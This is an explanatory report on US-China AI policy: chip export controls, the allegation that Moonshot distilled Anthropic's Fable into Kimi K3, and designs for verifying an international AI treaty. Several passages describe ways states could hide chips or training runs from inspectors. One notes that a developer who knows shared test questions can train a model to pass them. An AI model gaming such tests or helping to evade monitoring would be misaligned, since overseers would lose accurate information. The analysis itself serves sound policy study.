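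Guo Jiakun, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. But China has claimed similar powers. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export certain goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, but it suspended the requirement for a year as part of a trade truce.

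### The accusations about Kimi K3

On 22 July 2026, six days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, publicly accused the company of copying an American model, writing that the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable for the development of its K3 model". Moonshot had allegedly built a platform that switched between different ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. Kratsios also wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to AsiaOne's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. He didn't say that K3 was one of those models, so the common claim that Moonshot trained K3 on banned chips in Thailand goes further than he did.

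Moonshot's use of the chips may have been legal until November if a Thai company owned the servers and Moonshot only rented them. A supplier would have needed a licence to send the servers to Moonshot itself, because Moonshot has its headquarters in Beijing. In the new rule, the bureau made several claims about the legal status of such earlier arrangements, and Morrison Foerster calls those claims "significant but contestable".

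Kratsios published no evidence for either accusation, as Exame's *Casa Branca acusa chinesa do Kimi K3 de burlar sanções* (2026) noted. Treasury Secretary Bessent said officials were finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones, according to AFP's *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*, but he gave no examples. The best public evidence came from outside the government. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published a statistical analysis in which K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. Claude's text on the web could partly explain this. In February, Anthropic had also linked more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot.

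Those exchanges took place months before Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Anthropic then had to suspend Fable, so it was available for only part of the five weeks before K3's launch. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers late in K3's training, but hardly for most of it.

Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that K3's performance came from original changes to its architecture, according to NDTV's *China Accuses US Of "AI Hegemonism" Amid Row Over Copied Models*. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reported that researchers quoted by the South China Morning Post also pointed to K3's technical innovations and to the lack of evidence for distillation. Moonshot's reply doesn't rule out distillation, since a model with a new architecture can still learn from Claude's answers. Moonshot seems likely to have trained on Claude's outputs at some point,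 but how much Fable contributed to K3 is unknown.

Another set of documents suggests that Moonshot used restricted chips inside China. According to filings with Beijing regulators that Bloomberg found, Moonshot signed contracts in August to rent 32 servers in China with Nvidia's B300 chips. Moonshot disputed the filings' accuracy, and after Bloomberg asked about them, the filings no longer mentioned the company, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia’s China Spy Fallout Deepens*. The contracts came after K3's release, so they can't explain how Moonshot trained it, but they give an idea of how much scarcity raises prices. The Standard's *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts* reports a value of 13.5 million yuan (about $2 million) per server, roughly four and a half times the American price.

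### Smuggled chips and the chips that reached Huawei

In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty to illegally exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, some of them to China. The largest suspected smuggling case remains open. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, and ChinaTalk reports that American officials have confirmed a criminal investigation. Nobody has established how many of those chips ended up in China.

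Huawei obtained some of its chips from TSMC even though American law had cut it off from the company in 2020. In 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart, opened one of Huawei's Ascend 910B processors and found a chip made by TSMC. TSMC had made a matching chip for Sophgo, a Chinese design company, and stopped supplying Sophgo. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. In March 2025 CSIS, citing government officials, reported that TSMC had made more than two million such chips and that Huawei had them all.

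A factory can follow the rules and still supply a banned company if it doesn't know who its customer is working for. The bureau therefore tightened customer checks in January 2025, in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Factories must now presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted data-centre chip, and the November rule leaves them fewer ways to show otherwise. ChinaTalk, citing the Financial Times, reports that TSMC and Samsung have begun pausing shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi.

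### Denying chips and regulating developers

The chip controls worked as intended when Moonshot dropped its Indonesian deal, but they placed no new duty on the company to test its next model. The US government has little power to regulate what Chinese companies do, even though it can deny them much of what they want.

Denying a company chips might even make some of its behaviour worse. Days after K3's launch, Moonshot had to stop accepting new users because it lacked compute, The Insider reported. A company that can't serve its customers has more reason to publish its weights and let others run the model. It also has less compute to spare for safety tests. These effects are plausible, though nobody seems to have measured them.

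Licences could connect the two approaches. The bureau will review applications for overseas data centres case by case, and ChinaTalk notes that the bureau has named no criteria. In principle, it could allow Moonshot to rent chips in Malaysia if Moonshot tested its models for dangerous abilities and let outsiders check the results. Moonshot would accept only if it got enough chips to make the testing and outside checks worthwhile and trusted Washington to keep supplying them.

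American policy has moved the other way. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, would have given some foreign data centres easier access to chips if they met security requirements, and would have controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration never enforced it, and the November rule abolished both parts, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The United States now has tighter controls on chips but has dropped its only export control written specifically for AI models.

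### Whether the controls buy time for safety

ChinaTalk estimates that each tenth of China's rented compute that the rule actually stops will delay Chinese developers by a little over a month in reaching a given level of frontier compute by the end of 2028. The controls make it safer for American developers to slow down, and supporters of pacing can see the delay as extra time for safety work, but no American law requires developers to use it that way. Mint expects some of the chips that Chinese customers give up to go to American companies, which may use them to build faster.

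Critics object that the controls also push China to make its own chips. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia loses sales because of the controls, called them "a failure" in May 2025, partly for this reason. China had wanted its own chip industry long before the 2022 controls, and set up a large state investment fund for it in 2014. But Chinese AI companies mostly preferred Nvidia's chips while they could buy them, so the controls gave Huawei customers it would have struggled to win.

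Whether this helps China catch up depends on whether it can buy chipmaking equipment as well as chips. Refusing to sell chips raises demand for Chinese ones, but China can make fewer of them if it can't buy the equipment. The objection is therefore strongest against a policy that blocks chip sales but allows equipment sales. If the AI Futures Project's forecast of Chinese chipmaking is right, the objection matters little for a slowdown of only a year or two.

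The effect on diplomacy is harder to judge. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the November rule, which it complained departed from the consensus between the two countries' leaders. In the same statement it asked for consultation and cooperation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Chinese officials have less reason to trust an offer of joint safety work from a government that is trying to cut their developers' supplies. But if the United States is ever willing to relax the controls, it could offer to do so in return for Chinese restraint.

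### American state laws and Chinese developers

California, New York and Illinois have laws that regulate frontier developers. These laws apply based on a company's size and its business in the state, so foreign-owned companies are not exempt. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. They must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework, and can be fined up to $1 million for a violation.

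Alibaba is easily large enough. Moonshot may fall outside the law because efficient models need less training compute. Training compute is commonly estimated at six operations per active parameter per token of training text. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 used 32 billion of its 1 trillion parameters at a time. If K3 used the same proportion, about 90 billion, and trained on 40 trillion tokens (an invented figure), its main training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of California's threshold. Later training would add to that total, but a model can evidently come close to the best American models and still stay below the threshold.

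If K3 was above it, California's attorney general would have to persuade a court that Moonshot did enough business in the state to be sued there. Selling access to Californians would help the state's case, but putting free weights on a website might not be enough. If the state won, it would still have to collect the fine, and Chinese courts are unlikely to enforce it. Alibaba has more to lose, because it has American investors and rents out computers in American data centres. California puts these duties on the developer, so an American company that only hosts K3 doesn't take them on.

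The states can therefore regulate Anthropic and OpenAI, have some influence over Alibaba, and can do little about a Chinese start-up that gives its model away.

### European rules and free downloads

American companies already have to follow some foreign AI rules. The EU AI Act applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. On the rough estimate above, K3 would be covered. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

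That is a real threat to a company like OpenAI, which has European customers to lose. OpenAI is unlikely to train a separate model for Europe, so the tests it runs for the Commission can benefit users everywhere. The companies have some bargaining power too. In 2024 Meta withheld its newest image-reading models from Europe, blaming unpredictable regulation. Still, Europe has made rules for American frontier developers even though it has none of its own.

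European law also covers models that companies supply free of charge, and its exemptions for open models don't free those with systemic risk from the safety duties. On paper, it therefore reaches Chinese open-weight developers better than Californian law does, but in practice the EU would have the same trouble collecting a fine from Moonshot. The Commission's code of practice gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply, but no Chinese company was on the list of signatories it published in August 2025.

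The threat of losing market access works when a company earns money in that market. A Chinese car maker shut out of the United States loses every sale it would have made there. If Washington banned K3, Moonshot would lose the fees that Americans pay to use it on Moonshot's servers, but it earns nothing directly when somebody downloads the weights. You "can't stop software at the border", as an editor put it in Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic*, and a ban couldn't prevent downloads from foreign websites.

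A ban would still affect businesses. A bank or hospital wouldn't build its systems on an illegal model, and American cloud companies would stop offering it. Moonshot would lose influence and some future customers, which might be enough to make the company negotiate. But criminals who wanted K3 for cyberattacks could keep using the copies they had, so the ban would mostly stop the people least likely to misuse it.

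## What an international agreement would have to contain

The US government can't make Moonshot, a Chinese developer, test its next model, but the Chinese government can. Under an international agreement, each government would bind the developers on its own territory in return for other governments doing the same. The negotiators would have to settle who joins, what the members limit, how they check one another's compliance, what happens when a member breaks the rules, and who can change them.

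### Who would have to join

The United States and China are the smallest group whose restraint would make much difference. The most detailed plan for an agreement between them comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. It wants governments to prevent the creation of superintelligence, AI much better than people at all mental work, until developers can build it safely. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published a draft treaty for this purpose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but let everyone else continue, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

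Two members might therefore be enough for a slowdown of a year or two. A longer one would also need Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which make most of the world's advanced chips and memory and some of the machines that chip factories depend on. If they joined, the members could cut off supplies to a country that stayed out. The next countries to bring in would be those that host large data centres, such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, because foreign developers can rent chips there. MIRI's researchers expect nearly all other countries to follow once the two leaders sign, some to get access to AI infrastructure and others under pressure from sanctions.

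### What the members would limit

The rules that address the danger most directly are harder to check than some others. A limit on the size of training runs is fairly easy to check, because inspectors can estimate the number of operations from the number of chips and how long they ran. The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and above 10²³ for further training of an existing model. A joint authority would have to approve and monitor any run between 10²² operations and the banned size.

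These limits are very low. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the draft would have made it illegal. Scher and colleagues chose cautious numbers because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they call them guesses. Size is also a crude measure of danger, since a fairly small model trained on the wrong data could do more harm than a larger one.

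A duty to test models addresses the danger more directly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND that had not yet been peer reviewed, gives the example of requiring developers to measure how much a new model helps people obtain weapons of mass destruction. They would have to fix any serious problem before wide release. This rule would let AI keep improving, which makes it easier to accept but less useful to people who want to pace its development. It also depends on good tests, and the science of testing models is still young.

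Rules on how models are used, such as Amodei's waiting period for new models, are the hardest to check, because inspectors would have to find out which model a company's researchers had been using. They could not learn this by counting computing operations.

### How governments could check

Baker and colleagues assume that companies and governments first declare which large groups of chips they own and what they use them for. Inspectors then check that the declared work took place and was within the rules, that the declared chips did nothing else, and that nobody has a large undeclared stock. A cheat will exploit the weakest check, so even perfect monitoring of known data centres would do little to stop cheating if thousands of chips have gone missing.

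The RAND paper describes six layers of verification: security features inside chips, taps on the cables between chips, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and government spying. Each layer could in principle support all of these checks. An earlier MIRI study, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), adds simpler methods such as counting chips and slowing the connections between them. Both papers assume the cheater may be a powerful government with billions of dollars to spend.

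Security features in chips could help inspectors verify what the chips are used for. Secure boot allows a chip to start only with approved software, which could sign a record of every job. Confidential computing could let an inspector run an agreed test on a secret model and see only the result. Nvidia and Huawei already make or have announced versions of this, and Britain's AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic. But a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and a government could attack its own chips with far more skill and with the manufacturer's help. If existing chips proved too insecure, replacing just four million of them would cost about $120 billion.

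Separate devices avoid some of these problems, because both countries could examine their design and manufacture. A network tap copies a random sample of the data passing between chips, and inspectors compare it with what the declared job should produce. Sensors measure power use and heat. Inspectors can also re-run random pieces of a declared training run in a small data centre that both sides trust, to see whether they get the same result. If the declared jobs account for nearly all of the chips' working time, too little is left for a secret one. This accounting is rarely exact, because developers often repeat operations to save memory. A run that needed 10²⁵ operations on paper might use 1.5 × 10²⁵, and a cheat could claim such repetition to hide other work.

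Scher and Thiergart's most practical idea doesn't require access to anyone's code. Inspectors would divide a data centre into pods of about 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones between them. Training a large model requires the pods to exchange huge updates constantly, so the slow connections would block it. The company could still serve its customers, because answering their questions mostly requires sending short pieces of text in and out. Image and video services might become impractical, though, and researchers are getting better at training across slow connections.

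The remaining layers rely on people. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254, so a secret project of that kind would require many people to keep quiet. An inspectorate could offer staff rewards and meet them regularly in private, so that a government couldn't easily silence them. This protection will weaken as AI systems do more of the work and projects need fewer people.

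The table sets out what each method could find and miss. The times are Scher and Thiergart's estimates.

| Method | What it could detect | What a determined state could hide | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and physical counts | Declared chips that disappear | Chips it never declared | Under a year |
| Chips that report their location | Chips that someone has moved | Chips whose secret key it has extracted, which lets it fake their location | 2–4 years |
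| New chips with secure records of their work | False or missing job records | Work on chips with a secret flaw | 2–5 years, including replacing old chips |
| Sealed monitoring processors added to existing chips | Activity that doesn't match the declared job | Work that exploits a flaw in the processor or its case | 1–3 years |
| Re-running samples of declared work | False accounts of training | Results forged well enough to pass the tests | 1–5 years |
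| Slow connections between pods | Chips working together on a large run | Training that needs little communication | Under a year |
| Tracking and interviewing experts | Breaches that staff know about | A small project with loyal, closely watched staff | Under a year |
| Satellites | Large data centres and power plants | Small sites in ordinary buildings | Under a year |

These estimates date from November 2024, but the work they depend on may hardly have begun. In 2025 Baker and colleagues found that most of the technical problems were getting little or no attention. RAND gives no comparable timetable in its summary of the layers, but it similarly concludes that whistleblower schemes, interviews and spying could begin soon, while states could probably get around the technical layers until researchers had made much more progress.

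Governments in a hurry could make up for immature verification technology by giving inspectors more access. An inspector who reads the code on a company's chips doesn't need sensor data to work out what the chips are doing, but might also leave with the company's most valuable secrets.

### How many hidden chips would matter

An Nvidia H100 can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. In practice a developer might get about 40 per cent of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. A country might hide 1,000 of these chips and use them for a training run of 10²⁵ operations, the size above which European law presumes a systemic risk. The run would take 10²⁵ ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) seconds, which is 25 million seconds or about 289 days. With 10,000 chips it would take about 29 days.

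| Hidden chips | Run of 10²⁴ operations | Run of 10²⁵ operations | Run of 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |

Inspectors and spies need time to notice a secret project. If the members want at least a year's warning of a training run of 10²⁵ operations, no country may hide more than about 790 chips in total. The threshold for declaring a cluster must be much lower, because a country that cheats could connect several small clusters, and fifty clusters of 16 chips make 800. The MIRI draft sets the threshold at the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Anything larger would have to be in a monitored building.

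Inspectors can't enforce such a line just by looking for suspicious buildings. Scher and Thiergart consider a state that spreads 100,000 chips over 20 sites and accepts costs perhaps 30 per cent higher than at a single site. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as roughly 5,500 American homes, which is too little to stand out. Even if the whole penalty were lost time, the 20 sites together could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in less than six weeks. They would therefore track every new chip from the factory, an easier task because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. The millions of chips already sold would be harder to track, because their owners would have to declare them or someone would have to find them.

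Any fixed limit on chips becomes less effective as algorithms improve, even if the chips are counted in H100 equivalents, which adjust only for faster hardware. Both MIRI papers use an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that 1,000 hidden chips could train in 289 days now would take them 96 days next year, 32 the year after and 11 the year after that. To keep a year's warning, members would have to cut the number of hidden chips they tolerate from 790 to about 30 within three years. By then, 16 chips could train the model in less than two years, compared with half a century today.

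This is why the MIRI draft also restricts research into more capable general AI, which is probably its least popular feature. Large permitted runs could use only methods on an approved list. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden research, few enough for intelligence agencies and interviewers to track. That seems optimistic, since ideas, unlike data centers, don't take up space or draw power. But testing new methods takes a lot of compute, so progress would probably fall below a factor of three if the big laboratories stopped their experiments. More of the danger would then come from single discoveries like the transformer, which, according to one study cited in the draft, reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

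Baker and colleagues conclude that no agreement could keep a particular AI ability out of reach forever. They see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced AI systems, so that governments can understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

### After a breach, and when the rules have to change

Inspectors will often find something odd rather than proof of cheating, such as a slightly high power reading or a few missing chips. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly severe responses: asking for an explanation, opening an investigation, demanding more intrusive checks at one site, having some chips switched off temporarily, and imposing a partial penalty. For a serious breach, the other members could stop complying, impose sanctions, cut off chip supplies, or in the extreme case attack the data centre. Most of these would hurt both sides and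 are most useful as threats. Where members are tempted to cheat, as in the prisoner's dilemma, the threatened harm has to outweigh what they would gain by cheating.

A government could also blame a private company for the breach. The RAND paper proposes requiring each government to report breaches on its own territory. A government that should have noticed a breach but didn't report it would then look complicit.

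A country willing to break the rules openly could expel the inspectors and use its declared chips. With 100,000 of them, it could finish a training run of 10²⁵ operations in three days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They left existing chips in place so that people could keep using AI, although destroying the chips and the factories that make them would give other countries perhaps a decade to react. The slow connections between pods would also delay the country, because it would first have to rebuild its network.

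The MIRI draft gives control to an executive council that initially has two members, the United States and China. The council approves challenge inspections (inspections of suspicious sites) and acts only by consensus. That seems to let either country block an inspection of its own territory, much as the Soviet veto protected Soviet biologists. The draft partly compensates by accepting that both countries will also use their own spies and satellites.

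If algorithms keep improving and the two members can't agree on a lower limit, the consensus rule also lets the agreement become looser every year without a vote. Negotiators could reverse this default by having the limit fall on a fixed schedule unless both countries agreed to stop it.

An agreement would also need to say when its limits end. Scher and colleagues suggest keeping them until alignment research has a years-long record of solving problems, there is broad agreement that its methods work, protection against misuse is strong, and a cautious development project is in place under worldwide monitoring. They say this could take decades. An official who thinks the danger is smaller, or who wants the benefits sooner, would choose a fixed term with an option to renew. A fixed-term agreement would be easier to sign, but a developer could prepare its next large model in advance and start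 training it on the day the agreement expired.

### Three designs

The MIRI draft is the most complete design available and would place the heaviest demands on its members. The United States would give up its lead, companies and investors would lose a great deal, and inspectors might leak secrets. The draft also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory. A compressed copy of Kimi K3 needs about 1,400 gigabytes, so a ministry or bank that wanted to run K3 on its own servers would have to put those servers in a monitored building. Scher and colleagues admit all the larger drawbacks and accept them because they consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction intolerable. They also admit that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist.

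If Russia joined under this draft, Sber and Yandex would have to accept inspectors and could not train anything above the limit. If it stayed out, the members would refuse to sell it chips and chipmaking equipment, put it under diplomatic and economic pressure, and possibly disrupt any dangerous project. American sanctions already cover much of this. The important change would be that a Chinese government bound by the treaty couldn't let Sber buy the Chinese chips it wants.

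Under a narrower agreement, the United States and China would exchange methods for testing models and tell each other about serious accidents, such as an AI agent breaking into another country's computers, without setting any limits. MIRI's researchers would also begin with this sort of openness and add limits later. The agreement would require hardly any inspection, and victims of accidents that cross a border could report them. The exchange could also give the two inspectorates some practice in judging the same evidence. But sharing a test for biological weapons skills risks revealing what the testers are worried about, and a developer who knows the questions can train a model to pass.

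The narrower design, an exchange of information, would not require anything of Russia. Russia could still use the published tests, and if it stayed out, the participants would miss only news of Russian accidents. But sharing information doesn't slow any developer down, so it would not address Johnson's and Amodei's worry about Chinese developers.

Some strategists doubt that governments need a treaty at all. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that rival states can already deter each other from seeking lasting dominance through AI by threatening sabotage. If one country tried, the others could secretly corrupt its training runs, attack its computers or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. To keep it stable, they want governments to announce in advance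 how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and give rivals some visibility into what happens inside them.

States could use this design without signing anything, but they would need much of the same information that a treaty requires. A training run of 10²⁵ operations on 10,000 chips lasts a month, and within that month a rival would have to discover it, decide that it was dangerous and act. Without an agreed limit, neither side would know which runs the other would tolerate. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as promising but finds that it would probably slow AI rather than stop it permanently, and that it risks military escalation. If developers learned to protect their projects against hacking and sabotage, rivals could deter them only by threatening missile strikes.

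Attacks may also lead a country to hide its programme. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq built a larger and more secret nuclear programme.

Deterrence also requires nothing of Russia, but it gives Russia more influence than the other designs do. A country can sabotage a frontier model without having one of its own, and Russia has skilled hackers and nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues would keep advanced chips from "rogue actors", meaning terrorists and small pariah states. Russia is too large to fit that description, and it might well decide for itself which American projects were intolerable.

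### What nuclear inspectors achieved

People who want an AI treaty often point to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970 and has 191 members. It let five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them for the time being. The others promised not to acquire any in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measure nuclear material in those countries, put seals on it and watch it with cameras.

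The inspectors have had successes. South Africa secretly built six bombs, then dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991. The IAEA was then able to check its account. In 1992, laboratory samples from North Korea showed that the government had produced more plutonium than it had declared.

Iraq shows how inspection can fail. It was a member in good standing during the 1980s while it secretly worked on enriching uranium, partly at a site that inspectors regularly visited. The inspectors checked the material Iraq declared and had little power to look elsewhere. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, the IAEA introduced broader inspections for countries that agreed to them. The agency still depends on outside help, and Baker and colleagues note that it has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

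Detecting a violation may not be enough to stop it, as North Korea's case shows. The IAEA can only report a violation, usually to the United Nations Security Council, and leave punishment to governments. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty lets members leave on three months' notice, and a country with 100,000 declared chips would need far less time than that for a forbidden training run.

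*The Perils of Pausing AI*, a Washington Free Beacon opinion article, regards this record as the main argument against a similar treaty for AI. It counts four more nuclear states since the treaty and argues that American protection did much more than the treaty to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The count is a little unfair, because Israel probably had its first weapons by 1967, before the treaty existed, and India and Pakistan never joined. North Korea is the only member that left and built a bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and nine have them today.

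The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason most countries never built a bomb. The Free Beacon is right that countries such as Japan and South Korea had less need of one because they expected the United States to defend them. But Sweden, which was neutral, also gave up its weapons research and signed the treaty. In an AI agreement, protection by a larger power would matter mainly to smaller countries. Neither the United States nor China would rely on the other's protection, so an agreement between them would be more like the Soviet-American arms treaties, in which each side destroyed missiles and inspected the other's bases.

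Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium because whoever controls the supply of either can set conditions on its use. In some ways chips are easier to control. Few factories can make advanced chips, and a forbidden training run needs hundreds or thousands of them, plus power and cooling, while about 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium is enough for a bomb.

Chips are harder to monitor than uranium because they give off no radiation and, from a distance, look like any other computer equipment. Power stations usually run on uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent and bombs need about 90, so an inspector can tell the two apart from a sample, whereas the same chip can be used to serve customers or train a forbidden model. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb is also about the same as it was in 1970, while the computing needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. And a state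 that has trained one dangerous model can copy it as often as it likes.

### The case against any binding treaty

McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, published by the legal website Lawfare, argue that governments cheat when their security or prosperity is at stake. They write that illiberal states would never consider themselves bound by a treaty and would use American restraint to catch up or race ahead. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, which violated a treaty banning such weapons, supports their argument, but that treaty had no inspectors. The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles did, and the Soviet Union destroyed more than 1,800 missiles under it. An authoritarian government can therefore keep to a binding limit for years, at least when the limit suits it and the other side can check.

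Their objection about access is harder to answer. They argue that inspectors checking an AI agreement would need to see models, data and code, and that no country would show its rivals such valuable secrets. American and Soviet inspectors lived outside each other's missile factories and watched what came through the gates, but they didn't need to see the designs. The closest equivalent for AI is counting chips and slowing the connections between them, which could enforce a cap on large training runs without revealing any code. The objection is strongest against a duty to test models, the sort of rule that many governments would find easiest to accept. Verifying that duty would require much deeper access, and the technology for giving it safely is not ready.

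McBride and Thierer also point out that nuclear weapons needed rare and bulky components, while training advanced AI is quickly becoming cheaper. The threefold yearly improvement in algorithms supports their claim about cost. This is a strong argument against a treaty meant to keep the same limits for decades, but a weaker one against a two- or three-year agreement, because a dangerous training run would still take many chips during that time.

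They also doubt that countries with different values could agree on what "safe" AI means. A cap on operations and a promise to report break-ins both avoid that question. The Free Beacon adds that it is too late to stop AI hacking tools, because Chinese hackers have already used an open-weight model against Taiwanese government websites. An agreement could not recall that model, but it could still delay stronger ones, and defenders could keep the tools they have.

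McBride and Thierer oppose "formally binding constraints" on American AI but call dialogue between countries about AI safety "wise". Their position would allow countries to exchange testing methods and accident reports.

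## What governments want and what they have agreed so far

In 2026 the United States and China began regular talks on AI and agreed to create a channel for warning each other about serious incidents, but neither accepted a written limit on what its developers may build. This roughly matches the position of McBride and Thierer, who would accept talks about AI safety but no binding limits.

### Washington's objection to global regulators

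In September, Trump called the warnings about AI a hoax. In his Shenzhen speech, he told the Asian and Pacific leaders that AI, which his government now calls "super intelligence", was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, according to The Daily Jagran. He didn't want other countries to manage it, though, and went on to reject "globalist regulation" in the speech's best-known line.

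His officials take the same position. Michael Kratsios told an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI. Before a meeting of the G20 group of large economies in September, a White House official said Washington would ask the members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, points out that the Americans were trying to prevent the creation of bodies that could write rules, rather than proposing rules they preferred. A dialogue with China doesn't raise this problem for the administration, because it gives nobody a vote on what American companies do.

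There is a reasonable case for the American position. A global regulator would mostly regulate American companies, since they are ahead, and most of its members would be countries with no frontier developer to lose. The United States has also already been outvoted over a body that only writes reports. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved the members of a scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against.

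But some of the dangers cross borders whether or not anyone governs them. The week of the G20 meeting, the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial regulators from many countries, warned finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability. Stan notes that the warning came from the kind of international body that Washington wants left alone.

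### Beijing's case for shared rules

Chinese leaders' first concern is access to the technology. In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping said that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country" and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices", The Daily Jagran reported. He urged countries to use open-source AI and offered to help poorer ones build their skills. On this view, a country that keeps its models private and restricts chips is hoarding the benefits of AI, which it could share by publishing its models.

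China argues that all countries should help make the rules for AI. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it declared that all countries have an equal right to develop AI and opposed exclusive groups that hold others back. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai, and China has since founded it. Beijing has promoted it mainly as a way to coordinate standards and share technology with developing countries.

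At the White House in September 2026, Xi also called for China and the United States to prevent the misuse of AI together and keep it under human control. He told Trump that the two countries compete in AI but "have even more reasons to cooperate", and should use their strengths "rather than guarding against each other", according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026).

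From China's position, an American call for a slowdown looks like containment, because an equal slowdown would leave China in second place. The chip rule that Washington released just before the Shenzhen meeting was consistent with that view. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said Washington should take concrete steps to undo the harm, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

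China has also taken steps at home. Besides requiring chatbots to pass an assessment, it published official guidance in September 2025 that lists loss of human control among the risks of AI. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments through an industry association in December 2024.

There are several reasons for doubt. China is behind, so it gains from almost any arrangement in which the leader shares. Open release wins users for Chinese companies but makes misuse harder to prevent, and misuse is the danger Xi says he wants to tackle with Trump. Endorsing "human control" commits a government to nothing until someone defines the term. Beijing also asks for the United Nations to be at the centre, where China can veto any Security Council action against it.

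Even so, Chinese leaders may be sincere. A government can worry about losing control of AI and still prefer remedies that help it catch up, just as American officials favour remedies that preserve the American lead. A better test of China's sincerity would be whether it accepted a limit that required it to give something up, but Washington hasn't offered one.

### Countries that live under other people's rules

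Other governments have a stake in AI besides the two with most of the frontier developers. In 2024 a UN advisory body reviewed seven international AI governance initiatives. The seven wealthy countries in the G7 belonged to all of them, and 118 countries belonged to none.

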